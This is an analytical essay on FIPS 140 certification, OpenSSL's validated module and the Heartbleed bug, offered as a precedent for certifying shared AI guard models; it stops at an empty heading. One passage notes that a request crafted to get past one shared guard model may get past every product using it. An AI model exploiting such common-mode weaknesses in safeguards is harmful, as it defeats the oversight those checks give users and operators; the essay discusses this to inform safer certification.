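# FIPS-validated cryptography, OpenSSL and Heartbleed as a precedent for certifying shared AI safety components

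## What FIPS 140, OpenSSL and Heartbleed are

FIPS 140 is the United States government's standard for cryptographic modules, the software or hardware that encrypts data, signs it and manages the keys. OpenSSL is a free software library that does this work for many websites and products, and part of its code has a FIPS 140 certificate. Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL that became public in April 2014, let attackers read memory from servers running the library.

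The American and Canadian governments have jointly certified cryptographic modules since 1995, and vendors build the certified modules into their own products. This long record of certifying a part that many products share includes one famous disaster, Heartbleed. People who want to certify the shared parts that keep AI systems safe have few better precedents, provided they get the facts right.

### The module and the standard

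A cryptographic module is a part of a product with a defined edge, called the module boundary, and the certificate applies to the code inside it. Other programs pass the module data and keys through a fixed set of function calls, and it returns encrypted text, a signature or a random number. Every certificate comes with a public document, the security policy, that describes the module and the rules for using it. OpenSSL states in its security policy that its module communicates only with the program that calls it. When the module loads, it checks that its file has not been altered and runs tests on itself, and if any test fails it performs no cryptography.

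The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly run the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which certifies modules, a process it calls "validation". US federal agencies must use validated modules when they protect data with cryptography, and NIST tells them to treat unvalidated cryptography as providing no protection. According to NIST's web page *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016, last reviewed November 2026), more than 1,000 modules have active certificates, and the programme has validated more than 5,000 since it began.

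FIPS 140-2 dates from 2001 and was in force at the time of Heartbleed. Its successor, 140-3, took effect in September 2019, and the CMVP began taking submissions under it a year later. NIST set 21 September 2026 as the end date for the older certificates, and since then only 140-3 certificates have been active. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* explains that 140-3 contains few requirements of its own and refers instead to an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. That standard sets requirements in 11 areas at four levels of strictness, and a companion standard gives laboratories the methods for checking them. Some of the areas, such as physical security, are important for a sealed hardware device but do not apply to a software library.

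### From the vendor to the certificate

A vendor that wants a certificate settles on an exact version of its module, writes the documents that the standard requires and hires a testing laboratory. The laboratory must be accredited by the US National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program. Jason Lawlor (2025), in slides for an OpenSSL conference, counted 23 such laboratories worldwide. A separate NIST programme tests the individual algorithms, and the module needs those results before validation can continue.

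NIST's *Modules In Process* describes the next steps. The laboratory tests the module against a detailed list of checks for each requirement. It then sends the CMVP the complete set of documents and a signed letter recommending validation. CMVP staff make a quick first pass and return any comments, and the submission then waits until reviewers are free. The reviewers send the laboratory a single consolidated set of comments. The laboratory answers them, sometimes after more testing or paperwork, and the exchange continues until both sides have settled every point. After a final joint check, the CMVP assigns a certificate number and adds the module to its public list.

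The laboratory does the testing, and the government reviews the laboratory's evidence. NIST (2026) describes the CMVP's job as validating "third-party assertions" about modules. It also concedes that reviewers have struggled to keep up with the number of modules and the pace of software releases.

Most of the time goes on waiting. Lawlor put a typical validation at the lowest level at about a year, of which actual testing takes two to four months. NIST's *Modules In Process List* for 30 November 2026 had 181 submissions on it, and one of them had been pending review since August 2025. (The CMVP is not always to blame for such delays, since a submission also stays in that state until the laboratory has paid NIST's fee.)

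Validating OpenSSL's own module took longer than a year. The project began validating version 3.1.2 in 2022, and OpenSSL (2025) announced the certificate in March 2025. That October, OpenSSL (2025) reported that it had submitted a newer version, 3.5.4, which had already passed the algorithm tests and the laboratory's review. In September 2026, OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider*, a page that tracks the project's certificates and known vulnerabilities, still listed 3.5.4 as under CMVP review.

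The certificate a vendor receives is narrow. NIST's *Certificate #4985* (2025), for OpenSSL 3.1.2, runs until 10 March 2030 and lists each approved algorithm. The security policy identifies the module as three files, one for Linux and Unix, one for Windows and one for Mac. It also lists the machines the laboratory ran them on, which were two models of Dell laptop and two Mac minis, with five operating systems between them. The certificate does not cover neighbouring releases of OpenSSL. OpenSSL's *README FIPS* says that validation takes too long for the project to validate every minor release, and tells anyone who needs a validated module to build it only from a version that has a certificate. A product does not become validated by containing a validated module. The seller may advertise "FIPS 140-3 Inside", but NIST gives no assurance that the product uses the module correctly.

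### How OpenSSL is built

OpenSSL grew out of SSLeay, a library that Eric Young and Tim Hudson began in 1995. When they stopped work on it at the end of 1998, volunteers took over the code and released it as OpenSSL that December.

The OpenSSL library has two main layers, according to its architecture document. The upper layer, libssl, implements TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, and DTLS, a variant for traffic sent as separate packets. It depends on the lower layer, libcrypto, which provides general cryptography such as ciphers, signatures and hash functions, and the services that support them.

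When a browser opens a secure connection to a server that runs OpenSSL, code in libssl reads the incoming messages, tracks the progress of the TLS exchange and composes the replies. It calls libcrypto to derive keys and encrypt data. Because handling messages is different work from encryption, a programmer can make a serious mistake in it even when every cipher in libcrypto works correctly.

The FIPS module is a third piece, separate from both layers. It contains its own copy of the important algorithms and handles encryption requests on systems that an administrator has set up for FIPS use. The arrangement dates from the early 2000s, when a US military medical logistics programme sponsored a validation of OpenSSL because it could not afford a commercial library. The people who did the work separated out a smaller component to be validated. The CMVP granted that component a certificate in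 January 2006 but withdrew it four days later, and the module had no usable certificate until February 2007. This history comes from *Case Study* (Wheeler, 2013), an account written for the Institute for Defense Analyses of the later validation that produced the certificate in force at the time of Heartbleed.

Wheeler estimated that the old FIPS Object Module was about one-sixth the size of full OpenSSL and contained only the mature and most important functions. Since OpenSSL 3.0, the validated component has been the FIPS provider, a file that the library loads while running, and the same ratio may not hold for it. Like the old module, the provider supplies the cryptographic functions that TLS needs but does not contain TLS itself. Its security policy includes a required caveat that the validation tested no part of the TLS protocol other than the approved algorithms and the key derivation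 functions.

### Heartbleed

The bug was in the heartbeat, a minor feature of TLS. Either end of a connection can send a short message to check that the other is still there, and the other end replies with the same content. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, traces the feature to the needs of DTLS. Ordinary TLS has little use for it, because the underlying connection can already make the same check.

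A heartbeat request has four parts: one byte for the message type, two bytes stating the length of the content, the content itself, and at least 16 bytes of random padding. The receiver can check the stated length against the size of the message it received, but OpenSSL's code used the stated length without checking it.

Take a request whose content is the four-letter word "bird".

| | Honest request | Heartbleed request |
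|---|---|---|
| Stated length of the content | 4 bytes | 4,000 bytes |
| Content sent | "bird" (4 bytes) | "bird" (4 bytes) |
| Whole message, with type, length and padding | 23 bytes | 23 bytes |
| Content in the faulty server's reply | "bird" | "bird" and the next 3,996 bytes of memory |

For the second request, the server makes room for a reply of the stated size and copies 4,000 bytes into it, starting at the "b". The first four bytes are the word, the next 16 are the request's padding, and the other 3,980 are whatever was in the server's memory just beyond. That might be nothing of interest, another customer's password, or part of the private key with which the site proves its identity. The stated length is a two-byte number with a maximum of 65,535, so one request could return about 64 kilobytes. CISA's *OpenSSL 'Heartbleed' vulnerability (CVE-2014-0160)*, a US government alert, noted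 that an attacker could repeat the request as many times as it took to get the secrets. A malicious server could also use the attack to read the memory of a client that connected to it.

The encryption worked throughout the attack. The server correctly encrypted the leaked memory before sending it to the attacker, who did not need to break a cipher.

*Add heartbeat extension bounds check* (Henson, 2014) fixes the bug in a few lines. With the patch, the server calculates how long the message would be if its stated length were true, and discards the message without replying if that total exceeds the number of bytes received. For the request that correctly states a length of 4 bytes, the total is 1 + 2 + 4 + 16 = 23, which matches the 23 bytes received, so the server replies. For the request that claims 4,000 bytes, the total is 1 + 2 + 4,000 + 16 = 4,019, so the server discards it. The patch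 makes this change in two source files, one for TLS and one for DTLS, both in the directory that holds the libssl code.

OpenSSL's developers added the heartbeat feature, which contained the bug, on 31 December 2011 and released it in version 1.0.1 on 14 March 2012. Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, found the flaw on 21 March 2014, and the security firm Codenomicon found it independently on 2 April. On 7 April the project disclosed the flaw and released a fixed version, 1.0.1g. OpenSSL (2014) advised everyone on an affected version to upgrade. Older branches of the library were safe because they had no heartbeat code. The faulty code had been in public release for almost 25 months, and Durumeric and colleagues estimate that between 24 and 55% of popular secure websites were initially open to attack.

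The FIPS module that Wheeler describes received its certificate, #1747, on 27 June 2012, about three months after the Heartbleed bug was released. OpenSSL therefore had a current government certificate for most of the time between the bug's release and its disclosure. The certificate did not cover the code that contained the bug, as Minnoch (2014) pointed out in *OpenSSL Heartbleed Bug and FIPS*, written two days after the disclosure on behalf of the laboratory that had tested the module.

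### The AI counterpart

An AI safety component is a reusable part meant to keep an AI system safe. The main example is the guard model, an AI model that reads a request or an answer and labels it as allowed or not. The product around it then acts on the label, perhaps by blocking the text or passing it to a person. A company building a chatbot can use a guard model that somebody else made, just as a company building a web server can use OpenSSL. A guard model that many separate products rely on is a shared component. Sharing saves work and lets one careful examination serve everyone, but a request worded to get past the guard model in one product may get past it in all of them. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which many systems fail together because of a flaw in a part they share.

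Governments and buyers who want assurance about guard models could set up something like the CMVP, with accredited laboratories, public certificates and a rule that agencies buy only certified models. The experience with cryptographic modules is a precedent both for certifying guard models and for letting many products share them. To judge whether certification led to Heartbleed by pushing everyone onto one library, we need to check how vendors came to share the same modules and where in OpenSSL the bug was.

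## How the buying rule and the price lead vendors to reuse one module

Federal agencies must use validated cryptographic modules, so vendors need one to sell them encryption. NIST regards data encrypted by a module without a certificate as "unprotected plaintext", even if the module uses a strong cipher and experts have studied its code for years. If the CMVP revokes a module's certificate, agencies have to stop using the module.

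Many government contractors must follow the same rule, and so must companies that sell cloud services to agencies. The government approves those services through a scheme called FedRAMP, which requires FIPS 140, according to Jaroslav Reznik's *Leveraging OpenSSL*, a set of conference slides from the software company Red Hat. Wheeler adds that some companies with no obligation use validated modules anyway, to reduce their risks and help their marketing.

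Certificates also expire, because the CMVP keeps a module on its active list for five years. When the last FIPS 140-2 certificates lapsed in September 2026, agencies could keep using those modules in existing systems but could not buy them for new ones. A vendor that wants to keep selling to the government therefore needs a new certificate every few years.

The rule comes with no money, so Wheeler calls it an "unfunded mandate" for the agencies that have to follow it. Officials had assumed that suppliers would pay for validation and recover the cost by charging the government more. That can work for a company that sells its own module, but OpenSSL is free, so its developers can't recover the cost by raising its price.

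### What a certificate costs

A vendor that validates its own module pays the laboratory, NIST, and its own staff or consultants. Of these, only NIST publishes its prices. In 2026 it charges $16,000 to review a new module at the lowest security level and $19,000 at the highest, plus $3,000 or $4,000 if the report is unusually complex or poorly prepared. The fee at the lowest level has doubled from $8,000 in 2019. A vendor may also need a separate certificate for the source of random data that the module uses to make its keys, and NIST charges $5,500 for that review.

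Laboratories set their own prices, and NIST's *Information on CST Lab Accreditation and Fees* (2016) tells vendors to ask each one, so estimates of the full cost come from industry sources. As of August 2016, OpenSSL estimated in its notes on FIPS 140 that an uncomplicated validation cost about $50,000 and took 6 to 12 months. It warned that nobody could predict the completion date, even after work had begun. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that validating a hardware security module, a dedicated device that banks and others use to protect keys, can easily cost more than $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months.

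These two estimates concern different products, so they do not show that the price has quadrupled. A hardware device can need physical tests, such as checks on its tamper seals, that a software library does not need. The $50,000 figure for a simple software module is old, and the rise in NIST's fee alone makes it likely that the cost is now higher.

Validating the open-source OpenSSL module cost more than a simple private validation because many users wanted it on many platforms (combinations of processor and operating system). By 2015, a new validation of the module would probably have cost well into six figures.

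All these costs are per module, so a vendor that sells ten copies of its product pays the same for validation as one that sells ten million. A hundred vendors that share a module need only one full validation between them. This is the main reason the rule favours reuse. The incentive to reuse is strongest for small vendors. Apple, which can easily afford the fees, had four of its own modules on the CMVP's list of validations in process in November 2026.

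### How long vendors wait

The wait for a certificate can matter more to a vendor than the fees, since the vendor may lose sales to a competitor that already has one. In early 2024 the queue was so long that the CMVP offered provisional certificates to modules submitted before that January. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* counted only 19 modules validated under FIPS 140-3 by then, about two years after the CMVP began reviewing modules under that standard.

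*Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (Lawlor, 2025) reports that the provisional certificates did not shorten the wait much. Lawlor estimated that the whole programme had about 15 people. In late September 2025 it had 236 modules in process and had issued seven validations in August and September combined. At that rate, clearing the list would have taken more than five years, which is longer than a certificate lasts.

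Modules can spend most of the validation process waiting for a reviewer. The website sec-certs, which collects data on security certificates, tracks each module through the stages of validation. Its *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Amazon security chip covers 377 days, up to June 2026. The module waited 329 of those days for a reviewer. The first review then took 25 days, and the laboratory and the CMVP settled the comments in another 23. Another entry, for a Linux encryption module from the company TuxCare, lists 207 days of waiting followed by two days of review.

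The queue has since shrunk. Lawlor reported in October 2025 that the CMVP planned lighter reviews for some modules, including software at the lowest level, and hoped to clear the queue by the middle of 2026. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) shows 244 modules in process on 24 July, but by 30 November NIST's list had 181. Of the 172 modules it named, only 13 were waiting for a reviewer, nine of them for less than five weeks. About 50 were back with their laboratories to answer comments. A vendor that submits a module now will probably wait less than Amazon did, though the module must still be tested before the review and the comments answered afterwards.

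Waiting for a related certificate can also delay a submission. Geomys maintains the cryptographic module for the Go programming language on behalf of several clients. In *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026), Geomys reported that it had finished algorithm and functional testing of a new version but could not submit it because NIST had questions about the separate certificate for random data. The module received its own certificate, NIST's #5581, in November.

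*Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) describes the time for testing and validation as "often incompatible with industry requirements". It presents a project to shorten that time by automating much of the reporting and review, starting with software modules at the lowest level. If the project succeeds, separate validations will become quicker and perhaps cheaper, and vendors will have less reason to reuse somebody else's module.

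In April 2025, OpenSSL released version 3.5 with new algorithms designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The certificate for a module with those algorithms, #5586, came in November 2026, about 19 months after the release and 13 months after OpenSSL had submitted version 3.5.4 to the CMVP. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, expects that most customers who need a validated module with these algorithms will wait for the module's maintainer to get the certificate and for their own vendor to ship it, rather than take on the module, the laboratory work and the upkeep themselves. They also have few other modules to choose from, since only 23 of the 854 FIPS 140-3 certificate records that Hurst had collected by December 2026 covered at least one of the two main new algorithms.

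### Who paid for certificate #1747

In 2010 many organisations needed a new validation of OpenSSL. The existing certificates covered an old version of the module, which lacked important algorithms and did not run on newer systems such as Android. The technical work was not especially hard, but according to Wheeler, anyone could use the result, so each organisation hoped another would pay.

Steve Marquess, who ran a company called the OpenSSL Software Foundation, tried and failed to broker a joint agreement. A few organisations offered small sums, but many of the offers were valid only for a limited time, and he could never gather enough of them at once.

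DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended the standoff because it needed a validated module itself. It had built prototype software on Android using a recent version of OpenSSL, and the software could not meet the government's purchasing rules without one. DARPA agreed to pay the expected cost of a full validation for two platforms, both running Android 2.2 on versions of the ARM processor.

Once DARPA had committed its money, Marquess could offer other organisations the much cheaper option of adding their own platform or algorithm to a validation already under way. One sponsor soon paid for Windows 7, and others for several kinds of Linux and for HP-UX, Hewlett-Packard's version of Unix. A sponsor that wanted both the 32-bit and 64-bit versions of Windows 7 found that somebody else was already paying for the 32-bit one. In the end there were more than 12 sponsors, including four US government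 agencies. Marquess told Wheeler that "without DARPA funding, this validation would never have gone anywhere".

Sharing also caused delay. Under the main rule of the project, a new sponsor could pay for additions even if they held everyone up. The validation began in January 2011 with a target of 12 months and took 18. At least three of the extra months came from a few algorithms that the developers added late, though writing them had taken only a month. The delay was serious for at least one sponsor because it affected a government deployment. It mattered less to OpenGear, which mainly wanted to reassure its customers.

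The CMVP approved six more platforms less than two weeks after issuing the certificate, which covered 63 platforms by the end of August 2013. The new module also had a faster startup self-test, which took three seconds instead of three minutes. Because the module was free, users who had paid nothing also got these improvements.

This is the best evidence for pooling. DARPA had money for two platforms, and no single sponsor would have paid for 63. Wheeler also concludes that the sponsors were satisfied, and notes that at least half of the original ones paid for further work. That conclusion deserves some caution, because he relied heavily on private interviews and wrote the study for a programme of the Department of Homeland Security, which, as he discloses, later became a sponsor itself. But the growth from two platforms to 63 can be checked against the list the CMVP published.

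A government that told its agencies to buy only certified guard models could face the same standoff. If the best guard model were free to download, every user would gain from a certificate, but each would have a reason to let someone else pay for it. OpenSSL's validation started only when one buyer with an urgent need paid for the expensive first part.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that 100 vendors each need a validated module and that the same code would suit them all. Suppose also that a separate validation costs $50,000, as in OpenSSL's 2016 notes, and that a pooled one covering all their platforms costs $300,000.

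| | 100 separate validations | One pooled validation |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $5,000,000 | $300,000 |
| Cost per vendor | $50,000 | $3,000 |
| Full submissions to the CMVP | 100 | 1 |

Pooling saves 100 vendors $4.7 million, or 94% of the cost. Six vendors sharing one validation would each pay $50,000, the same as for separate validations. Pooling therefore saves money from the seventh vendor on, and each additional vendor lowers the share further. With 12 vendors, each would pay $25,000.

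Nobody wants to go first, because a vendor that started the pooled validation alone would have to pay $300,000, six times the cost of its own certificate. If it waited and another vendor paid, it would get the module for free. So even though each vendor can see that pooling would save the group millions, it may still wait, or buy its own certificate and get on with selling its product.

Sharing one module also reduces the reviewers' work. Another 100 modules would lengthen the CMVP's November 2026 list by more than half, and every other vendor in the queue would wait longer.

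The calculation overstates the case for pooling in two ways. It assumes that one module suits every vendor without changes, which is often false. It also leaves out the harm from a flaw in the shared module, which could affect all 100 products on the same day. A vendor deciding for itself will compare the $47,000 it saves with the harm a flaw would do to its own business, and it has little reason to consider the other 99 failures.

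### Putting another name on the certificate

A vendor can use OpenSSL's validated code under OpenSSL's own certificate. Many vendors want a certificate in their own name, although according to Reznik's slides they do not need one.

The older way to get one was private-label validation. Marquess explained on an OpenSSL mailing list that the vendor builds its own copy from the validated module's source code and has that copy validated separately. The new module appears on the public list under a name such as "Acme Corp. Crypto Module 1.0".

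OpenSSL supplied its old FIPS module as source code, and anyone who built it exactly according to the instructions could use it as validated cryptography. Vendors had to get their own validation if they needed even a tiny change to the code or the build process, or a higher security level than OpenSSL's certificate offered. Some vendors chose to get their own validation for unchanged code, either for marketing or to manage their risks.

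Marquess gave another motive. A vendor on the CMVP's list of validations in process could complete some government purchases before the certificate arrived, and to get on the list it had to sign a contract for a validation of its own.

A private-label certificate was fairly cheap because the code had already been validated. Marquess's company at one time sold a $30,000 package covering two uncomplicated platforms. It stopped doing private-label work in 2015.

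Vendors were much more willing to pay for their own certificates than for a shared one. By 2016 OpenSSL again needed a new validation. Government sponsors had backed all five earlier open-source validations. Several companies offered to fund the new one, some generously, on terms that guaranteed them a private certificate but not a public one. According to OpenSSL's 2016 blog post *FIPS 140-2*, SafeLogic finally agreed to pay on the condition that nobody, including SafeLogic, could use the new module until everyone could. SafeLogic had a commercial reason to agree. The post predicted that many companies would build products on the module but few would want to handle a validation themselves, so SafeLogic would be well placed to sell them help.

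OpenSSL now offers rebranding, which is simpler than private-label validation. The module is unchanged, and the CMVP issues a second certificate for it with the customer's name in place of OpenSSL's. Under the terms OpenSSL (2023) set out in March of that year, customers with a premium support contract could have one free rebranding a year. The new certificate listed the same platforms as the original, and the customer could pay a laboratory to add more later. The customer could not pass the rebranded module to another company to rebrand again. The CMVP had issued the first of these certificates by June 2023, and OpenSSL (2023) told other companies that they needed only to sign a premium support contract and ask.

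Hurst reports that OpenSSL is offering the same service for certificate #5586. A vendor can reuse the validation of module version 3.5.9 as long as it leaves the code unchanged, but adding a platform takes a separate submission to the CMVP.

A rebranding is a small job for NIST, which charges $2,500 for it instead of at least $16,000. If all 100 vendors in the example wanted their own names on the certificate, NIST's fees would add $250,000 to the pooled cost. The total would still be only $550,000, or $5,500 per vendor, before any laboratory charges.

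The price a vendor pays depends on the supplier. A December 2025 copy of OpenSSL's price page lists premium support, including rebranding, at $65,000 a year. That is more than the 2016 estimate for a whole validation, and a vendor that kept the contract for the five-year life of a certificate would pay $325,000. The contract also includes direct help from the people who maintain the library, so a vendor that wants only the certificate may find it poor value. Red Hat charges nothing for rebranding its own version of the OpenSSL module if the customer runs it on a Red Hat product, although the customer still pays the laboratory. wolfSSL, which makes a competing library, also sells rebranded certificates.

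| What the vendor does | Name on the certificate | Can it change the code? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses OpenSSL's module as it is | OpenSSL | No | Free |
| Rebrands the module | The vendor | No | $65,000 a year for OpenSSL's support contract; laboratory fees only for Red Hat customers |
| Gets a private-label validation | The vendor | Yes | Once $30,000 for two simple platforms |
| Validates a module of its own | The vendor | Yes | About $50,000 for a simple one in 2016 |

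Testing laboratories also encourage reuse. Lawlor, whose company tests modules, advised vendors to "take the well worn path" by adopting a validated open-source module or rebranding OpenSSL's. This advice makes sense for an individual vendor, because reviewers do not accept partial compliance and have more to question in an unusual design.

Eight of the modules on the public list in November 2026 had "OpenSSL" in their titles, and they belonged to six companies: Canonical, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Oracle, SAP, Thales and Wind River. A rebranded module need not mention OpenSSL in its title, so there may be others. An agency that buys from five vendors, each with a certificate in its own name, may therefore be running the same code in all five products.

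## Whether certification caused Heartbleed's reach

FIPS validation is slow and expensive, so vendors share validated modules to avoid the fees and queues. A popular account of Heartbleed blames certification for how far the bug spread, because a bug in one of a few shared libraries reaches every product that uses it at the same time. That explanation holds only if the bug was in the code that vendors shared to get a certificate, or if certification at least explains why so many servers ran OpenSSL.

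### Where the bug was

Heartbleed was a bug in libssl, which no certificate covered. Minnoch quoted OpenSSL's Steve Marquess confirming that the FIPS module was "completely unaffected". The strong form of the popular account is therefore false, because vendors did not get Heartbleed from the FIPS module they shared.

A vendor could use another company's validated module and still have the bug. SafeLogic sells such a module, and the ordinary OpenSSL library can call it. In *SafeLogic Responds to Heartbleed*, Potter (2014) told SafeLogic's customers on 8 April 2014 that there was "no FIPS impact" but "a security impact". He urged them to patch OpenSSL immediately and replace their keys.

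Turning on FIPS mode made no difference either, because it changes which code does the encryption but doesn't affect the heartbeat code. One reader of Minnoch's post asked how the module could be unaffected when the main website about the bug listed FIPS users as vulnerable. The reply explained, by analogy, that the module and the bug were in different parts of OpenSSL.

Certification could still have spread the bug indirectly. A vendor that wants OpenSSL's validated module will normally run the rest of OpenSSL around it, including libssl, so a certification requirement that covers only the module can increase the use of uncertified code. Some evidence of this comes from a different flaw, fixed in June 2014, which affected TLS clients in every version of OpenSSL. *Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL related to ChangeCipherSpec, DTLS, SSL_MODE_RELEASE_BUFFERS and ECDH ciphersuites* (2014), a bulletin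 from the network equipment maker Juniper, lists two of the company's remote-access programs, Network Connect on Windows and Junos Pulse on Apple's iOS, as vulnerable only in their FIPS versions. The ordinary versions must have used other TLS code, or they would have had the flaw too.

Juniper apparently put OpenSSL into those two programs for customers who needed validated cryptography. If it used version 1.0.1, those customers were also exposed to Heartbleed, while customers with no federal rule to meet were not. But the same bulletin lists Pulse on other systems as vulnerable with or without FIPS, so Juniper must have had other reasons for using OpenSSL there.

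### Why so many servers ran OpenSSL

OpenSSL was in use long before it had a usable certificate in 2007. According to Wheeler, the military logistics programme that sponsored the first validation had already chosen the library in 2001, partly because the programme's developers thought it was technically efficient. In this case, people certified OpenSSL because they were already using it.

Companies also used OpenSSL because its licence let them build it into commercial products without paying, and because few of them had staff who could write their own TLS code.

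Much of the library's reach came through Apache and nginx, two free web server programs that normally rely on OpenSSL for secure connections. Together they ran more than 66% of active websites in April 2014, according to Netcraft's *Half a million widely trusted websites vulnerable to Heartbleed bug*. Many of those sites offered no secure connections or ran an OpenSSL version without the bug. Netcraft found the heartbeat feature active on 17.5% of secure sites, and on a higher share of the most popular ones. Sites with the feature included Twitter, Yahoo, Dropbox, the game shop Steam and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Australian banks and most Apache users do not need a FIPS certificate to run a website.

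*Measuring Popularity of Cryptographic Libraries in Internet-Wide Scans* (Nemec, Klinec and colleagues, 2017) estimated OpenSSL's share from the public keys that servers send to visitors. An RSA key, the usual kind at the time, contains the product of two large secret primes. Each library picks its primes slightly differently, which leaves a trace in the product.

OpenSSL, for example, rejects any prime that is one more than a multiple of 3. It could accept 5 and 17, whose product, 85, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. The product of any two large primes that pass the test also leaves a remainder of 1. A library without the rule might pick 5 and 7, whose product, 35, leaves a remainder of 2.

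A single key with a remainder of 1 proves little, because other libraries also produce such keys. With millions of keys, however, the researchers could calculate which mixture of libraries best explained the overall pattern. They used each key's remainders on division by 3 and by 4, along with six of its leading bits. In simulations, the expected error was within one percentage point.

OpenSSL had generated more than 84% of the keys on the million most popular websites. Its share across all secure servers was already about 57% in 2010, when its FIPS certificates covered only an outdated module, and had reached about 70% by 2017. OpenSSL had also generated more than 96% of the keys that programmers used to log in to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

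The same method gives a rough upper limit on how many keys came from the FIPS module. The module chose its primes differently from ordinary OpenSSL, so the researchers could distinguish its keys from ordinary OpenSSL keys, but not from those of several other libraries. Together, the module and those libraries accounted for 0.9% of the keys on the million most popular sites in March 2017.

This limit is approximate, because it dates from three years after Heartbleed and an operator can generate a key on one machine and use it on another. A vendor might also choose OpenSSL because a FIPS version exists, but ship the ordinary version to most customers. But even if FIPS accounted for ten times as many keys, it would not explain most of OpenSSL's use on the web.

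### OpenSSL among certified products

The available counts suggest that OpenSSL is less dominant among certified modules than on the open web, the opposite of what we would expect if certification were the main reason for its popularity. In *The use of OpenSSL in Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certifications*, Ukrop and Peňáz (2025) searched the public documents of 5,049 FIPS 140 certificates, along with those of certificates from Common Criteria, an international scheme that certifies the security of whole products.

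| Group | Measure | OpenSSL's share |
|---|---|---|
| All FIPS 140 certificates | Documents mention OpenSSL | 819 of 5,049 (16%) |
| New FIPS 140 certificates since 2017 | Documents mention OpenSSL | About 25% |
| Vendors with FIPS 140 certificates | At least one certificate mentions OpenSSL | 291 of 1,064 (27%) |
| All Common Criteria certificates | Documents mention OpenSSL | 1,084 of 6,446 (17%) |
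| Million most popular websites, 2017 | OpenSSL generated the RSA key | More than 84% |

The figures in the table are not directly comparable. One certificate may cover a module in a rare device or in millions of servers, and many certified modules are hardware for which OpenSSL was never an obvious choice. The share of certificates that mention OpenSSL is higher for products more similar to web servers, at more than 35% of the Common Criteria certificates for network systems, operating systems and detection systems.

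The search also matches the name OpenSSL whether or not a product uses the library, so it would count a document that describes BoringSSL, Google's modified version, as "a fork of OpenSSL". Most documents that contain the name use it only a few times. Renewed certificates can make one product count twice. Other errors make the count too low, because the software cannot read some of the files and a vendor that rebrands OpenSSL's module may leave out the original name.

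OpenSSL still appears in far more of these documents than the other open-source libraries do. Network Security Services, which Firefox uses, appears in 109 FIPS certificates, BoringSSL in 57 and Libgcrypt in 39. A serious flaw in OpenSSL's validated code could therefore affect many certified products at once.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Wheeler's statement in 2013 that "it is reported that most FIPS validations today are based on OpenSSL". Wheeler gave no count and named no source. If 25% of the certificates since 2017 mention OpenSSL and 16% of all certificates do, the share before 2017 must have been below 16%. The earlier period includes many certificates issued before OpenSSL had a validated module, so the share in 2013 may have been higher. But "most" would be right only if many vendors had used OpenSSL without naming it. Some private-label vendors probably did, but "most"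 looks like an exaggeration.

The share of new certificates that mention OpenSSL has grown since Heartbleed, so the worry that many certified products depend on the same code may be more justified now than in 2014.

### Geer on monoculture

Dan Geer was chief information security officer at In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works for the US intelligence agencies. In Lawfare's *Heartbleed as Metaphor* (2014), he called Heartbleed a common-mode failure and compared shared software to a monoculture, a field planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy. He argued that a flaw can cause failure across the whole internet only where nearly everyone runs the same software.

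Geer thought Heartbleed did not quite meet that standard. It affected the servers of a fraction of online merchants, and he asked readers to imagine a similar flaw in every client as well. Heartbleed was a warning because its costs were still substantial.

Geer suggested that people could blame the bug on complexity, lack of investment or poor planning. Internet standards accumulate so many options that no one person knows them all, and the heartbeat, which ordinary TLS hardly needed, is a good example. Few people pay for safety reviews of open-source code. Organisations had deployed OpenSSL in critical places without a plan to repair it.

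Certification is not among these causes. One of the remedies Geer considered is close to certification, since developers would have to prove that a new system could do no harm before anyone deployed it, as drug companies do in clinical trials. Geer expected this to be difficult because security depends on how people run a system as well as how they build it.

The essay is an argument from analogy and contains no measurements of its own, so it cannot show why OpenSSL became so common. But it does explain why the danger remains whatever the reason, since a flaw in a shared library harms a company whether it chose the library for the certificate or because it was free.

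### Whether certification work took time from code review

Certification might also have contributed to Heartbleed by taking up the time of the few people who could have caught the bug. In April 2014 Marquess described the project's finances in an essay, *Of Money, Responsibility, and Pride*, which Zeus News republished. His company, the OpenSSL Software Foundation, typically received about $2,000 a year in donations and charged $250 an hour for its developers' work, so a year of donations would have paid for about eight hours.

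The company earned most of its money from contracts, and its annual revenue had never exceeded $1 million. Stephen Henson was the only member of the team without a full-time job elsewhere. Marquess, who had been an ordinary consultant to the US military, was shocked to learn that he had been earning more than five times as much as Henson. In the week before he wrote the essay, about 200 people donated roughly $9,000 in total. Marquess thought OpenSSL needed at least six full-time developers.

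FIPS validation was one of four kinds of contract work, along with technical support, new features and custom consulting. Marquess wrote that it "diverts scarce manpower from improving OpenSSL proper" and that it arguably made the code worse. He had some reason to exaggerate because he was appealing for general funding, but he also earned money from FIPS contracts and was criticising his own product.

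Poul-Henning Kamp, a software developer, went further in ACM Queue in 2014. He called the foundation a consultancy for FIPS tests and wrote, "that is pretty much all it does". Marquess's list of contracts suggests this was unfair.

The dates fit the theory, since OpenSSL's developers added the heartbeat code at the end of 2011, about a year into the validation that led to certificate #1747.

The developers reviewed the heartbeat code and missed the bug, as did every security researcher and large company that looked at the code over the next two years. More hours of review might have helped, but Marquess's account makes it doubtful that fewer FIPS contracts would have freed those hours. With few exceptions, his customers paid for specific results, not code review, whatever the contract. His company also had about $100,000 in signed contracts, or 400 hours at its usual rate, that nobody was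 free to work on. The developers were already putting their jobs, their families and OpenSSL ahead of paid contract work.

Without FIPS money, Henson might also have had less time for OpenSSL. He had no other job and contracts were his only significant income, so he might have had to find work elsewhere. FIPS work probably took some attention away from the rest of the project, but neither Marquess nor Wheeler says how many hours developers spent on it in late 2011. This distraction is a plausible contributing cause of the bug, but nobody has shown that it was decisive.

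### Whether certification kept users on safer versions

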